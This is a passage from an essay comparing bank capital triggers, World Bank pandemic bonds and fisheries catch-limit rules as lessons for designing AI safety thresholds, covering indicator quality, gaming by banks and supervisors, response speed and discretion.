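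Regulators promptly took the final step, closing the bank. They closed 105 of 117 critically undercapitalized banks within 90 days and the rest within 129. State regulators, who often face heavy pressure to keep a local bank open, could point to a legal duty to close it.

Closing banks promptly still led to losses because their assets were worth much less than their book value. *A Comparison of Small Bank Failures and FDIC Losses* (Balla, Mazur and colleagues, 2017) puts the market value of a failed bank's assets at typically 75 to 85 percent of book value during a crisis. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 on its books and debts of $98, so it has just reached the 2 percent capital threshold. If the assets are really worth $80, closing the bank leaves a shortfall of $18. To avoid a loss, a regulator relying on the bank's accounts would have had to close it when its reported capital was still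 about 20 percent.

Prompt corrective action may have done more good for banks that never reached a trigger. Balla and colleagues found that 5.7 percent of small banks failed between 2007 and 2013, compared with 7.6 percent between 1986 and 1992, although the later recession was worse. Higher capital was one reason, and FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to avoid the restrictions. New international capital standards arrived at about the same time as the rule, so nobody can say how much of the improvement the rule caused. Among the banks that did fail, average losses to the fund rose from 21.0 to 26.3 percent of assets, after subtracting the banks' remaining equity.

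### Who delayed the bad news

Banks report their own capital, and troubled banks tended to put off setting money aside for bad loans until examiners made them. Between 2008 and November 2010, half of the FDIC-supervised banks with the worst rating had to make material corrections to their accounts. Some bankers were probably hiding losses and others sincerely expected property prices to recover, but the effect on the trigger was the same. Balla and colleagues found that interest a bank had recorded as income but not yet received predicted both failure and larger losses. Banks have discretion over this entry, and it can conceal borrowers who have stopped paying.

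In *When time is not on our side* (2017), Cole and White estimated what the delay cost by recalculating the capital of 433 failed banks with ratios that recognise bad loans sooner. By this measure, the banks crossed the 2 percent line an average of 12 to 18 months before regulators closed them, according to Florida Atlantic University, where Cole works. Earlier closure could have saved as much as $18.5 billion of the $49.8 billion that the failures cost the FDIC. Because the sample contains only failed banks, it can't be used to estimate how many surviving banks would have been closed under the stricter ratios.

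Some supervisors helped banks avoid the trigger. On 9 May 2008 the savings bank IndyMac received $18 million from its parent company and recorded the money as if it had arrived by 31 March. A regional director of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had authorized the false date. American Banker's *OTS Official Suspended for IndyMac Backdating* reports that without the money, IndyMac's capital ratio would have been 9.98 percent, just under the 10 percent threshold. The bank would then have needed the FDIC's permission to keep taking brokered deposits, of which it held $6.3 billion. IndyMac failed two months after receiving the money.

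The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) found five more institutions that had backdated capital. In one case, a senior official in Washington had directed the backdating. The regulator made only one of the six reverse the entry. It called the IndyMac payment a small factor in that bank's failure, which is plausible given the size of the bank's losses. But the episode matters for AI because the gaming happened at an agency that owned no shares in the bank. A public regulator may also be reluctant to announce that a company it supervises is in trouble.

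The same weakness reappeared in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed at an estimated cost to the fund of $22.5 billion. Both had strong capital measures the year before. Supervisors had identified problems as early as 2018 but took no enforcement action. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) again asked Congress for triggers based on something other than capital, such as poor management or heavy exposure to one kind of asset. Congress had not acted by February 2026, 35 years after GAO first proposed its tripwires.

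### Pandemic bonds

After the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2013, governments wanted money to reach poor countries quickly in the next outbreak. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged $105 million of similar contracts with insurers. Investors received interest, which donors partly funded through premiums. If an outbreak met certain conditions, investors would lose some or all of their principal, and the Bank would give that money to the affected countries.

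The conditions for a coronavirus appear in the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020). An outbreak had to meet all of them.

| Condition | When Covid-19 met it |
|---|---|
| At least 250 cases | Late January 2020 |
| At least 250 deaths in the Bank's borrowing countries | About 1 February |
| At least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries | Late February |
| More than 20 percent of cases confirmed | Before the end of March |
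| At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began | 23 March |
| Exponential growth in cases in the borrowing countries | 31 March, confirmed on 16 April |

The World Health Organization had called Covid-19 a pandemic on 11 March, before the outbreak met the last two conditions. Confirming the growth condition took another 16 days because an independent firm had to compare two weeks of data. On 27 April the Bank allocated the maximum payout for a coronavirus, $195.84 million, to 64 countries. It finished transferring the money by 30 September, nine months after China reported the outbreak.

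The Wall Street Journal's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020) reports that disaster-aid specialists criticised the delay. Reported cases in the poorest countries rose from 4,653 when the outbreak met the last condition to 35,195 on 24 April, according to Artemis, a news site that covers this kind of bond. An earlier Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, from 2018 to 2020, killed more than 2,000 people but never caused enough deaths in a second country to trigger a payout.

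The World Bank argues that the money came early in the pandemic for the countries it was meant for, since the poorest countries had only 0.62 percent of the world's reported cases when the outbreak met the last condition. That is a fair point, although countries that do little testing also report few cases. The Bank adds that the insurance paid out almost twice the $107.2 million that donors paid in premiums. But any insurance looks like good value after the rare disaster it covers, and the payout averaged only about $3 million per country.

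The design was slow partly because investors, who stood to lose money, wanted conditions that nobody could dispute or manipulate. An easier trigger would also have meant higher premiums. Because every condition had to be met at once, the trigger had to wait for the slowest one. In the earlier example of three independent AI tests, responding to any one of them caught 94 percent of dangerous systems, while waiting for all three would catch only 22 percent.

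The Bank also had a smaller cash fund, which a committee could release at its discretion. The fund paid $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in Congo, including the one that the bonds did not pay out for, and the money was sent within days of each approval. The Bank did not renew the insurance when the bonds matured in July 2020.

### Catch limits for fish

Fisheries managers usually set a catch limit for each stock once a year. A harvest control rule fixes in advance how that limit depends on the estimated size of the stock. Under the "40-10" rule, which managers use for many bottom-dwelling fish on the US Pacific coast, fishing can continue at the normal rate while a stock is above 40 percent of its estimated unfished size. Below that point the limit shrinks steadily, reaching zero at 10 percent.

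This gradual response is better than the banking rule in that a small error in the estimate changes the catch only slightly, and nobody gains much by manipulating the estimate to cross a threshold. IndyMac's 0.02 percentage points mattered only because the rules changed abruptly at 10 percent.

*Identifying management actions that promote sustainable fisheries* (2021), by Michael Melnychuk and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of fisheries with and without harvest control rules. It covers the management histories of 288 stocks worldwide. The rules helped to reduce overfishing and rebuild stocks. Rebuilding plans, which managers adopt for stocks that are already depleted, had a larger effect. The study separated the measures statistically, but countries that adopt strict rules also tend to have better surveys and enforcement, which may explain some of the apparent benefit.

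Politicians often allow more fishing than scientists recommend. In *Landing the blame* (2016), Griffin Carpenter and colleagues found that European Union ministers set about seven in ten catch limits above scientific advice between 2001 and 2015. The average excess fell from 42 to 10 percent over the period, but the share of limits set above advice did not fall. Much of this advice was not binding, so ministers had kept the discretion to exceed it.

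Canada's northern cod is the best-known failure. The government's policy was to catch about a fifth of the fishable stock each year. In 1989 scientists realised that they had been badly overestimating the stock, which meant the limit under the policy should be about 125,000 tonnes. Ministers feared for jobs and set it at 235,000. They closed the fishery in 1992, putting some 30,000 people out of work. The override made things worse, but much of the damage had already happened, because managers had for years applied a reasonable rule to inflated estimates and allowed far more fishing than they intended.

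The threshold for northern cod also changed later. In 2023 government scientists extended their data back to 1954 and lowered the reference point below which the stock is classed as "critical". That put the stock in the "cautious" zone although the number of fish had barely changed, and the government reopened the commercial fishery in 2024. The revision may well have been good science, but outsiders will find it as hard to judge as Anthropic's changes to its thresholds.

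The countries that fish mackerel in the north-east Atlantic have generally accepted scientists' recommended limit on the total catch, but for years they could not agree on how to divide it. Each set its own quota, and together the quotas far exceeded the limit. An AI treaty would face the same problem, because agreeing on a threshold is not much use if every party expects the others to make the cuts.

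### Comparing the three with AI

| | Bank capital | Pandemic bonds | Catch limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the indicator | Objective, but late and based on the banks' own valuations | Clear, but dependent on countries' testing | Early enough to act on, but sometimes badly wrong |
| Gaming | By banks and some supervisors | Little opportunity, since an outside firm did the calculation | Mostly by setting limits above the advice |
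| Speed of the response | Usually within 90 days for closure | Four months to allocate the money, nine to transfer all of it | Usually yearly |
| Discretion | Wide at first, narrow at the end | Almost none once the conditions were set | Wide where the rule is not binding |

Removing discretion made the response more reliable but did not fix poor indicators. Bank regulators met their deadlines for closing banks, and the World Bank paid what the contract required, yet both acted after much of the harm had happened. When bank supervisors had discretion, they saw trouble early and had the power to act, but many waited while the bank was still profitable. This supports making a mild early response compulsory for AI as well, instead of leaving everything before the emergency to officials' judgement.

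The comparison is weakest on evidence. GAO could test which measurements predicted failure because hundreds of banks had failed and thousands had not. It calculated, for example, that a one-standard-deviation increase in a bank's share of bad loans raised its chance of failing within a year from 2.8 to 7.8 percent. Fisheries scientists can check last year's estimate against this year's survey. AI developers release only a few frontier models a year, and none has yet caused the kind of catastrophe the thresholds are meant to prevent, so nobody can calculate how much warning a biology test gives.

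Banks and fish stocks also change more slowly than AI in ways that matter for measurement. A capital ratio means much the same thing from one decade to the next, whereas an AI test can saturate within months. An annual decision is often adequate for a fish stock, but two generations of AI models may appear in a year. Even in banking, the restrictions had too little time to work, because the median time from undercapitalization to failure was two quarters.

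Finally, Congress put existing agencies in charge of the banking triggers. Examiners had a legal right to see a bank's books, and the FDIC had staff, money and long practice in closing banks. It could also sell a failed bank to a healthier one, which kept the branches open and the depositors calm. An agency that shut down an AI developer could not deal with a dangerous model that way, because a sale would only transfer the model to a competitor.
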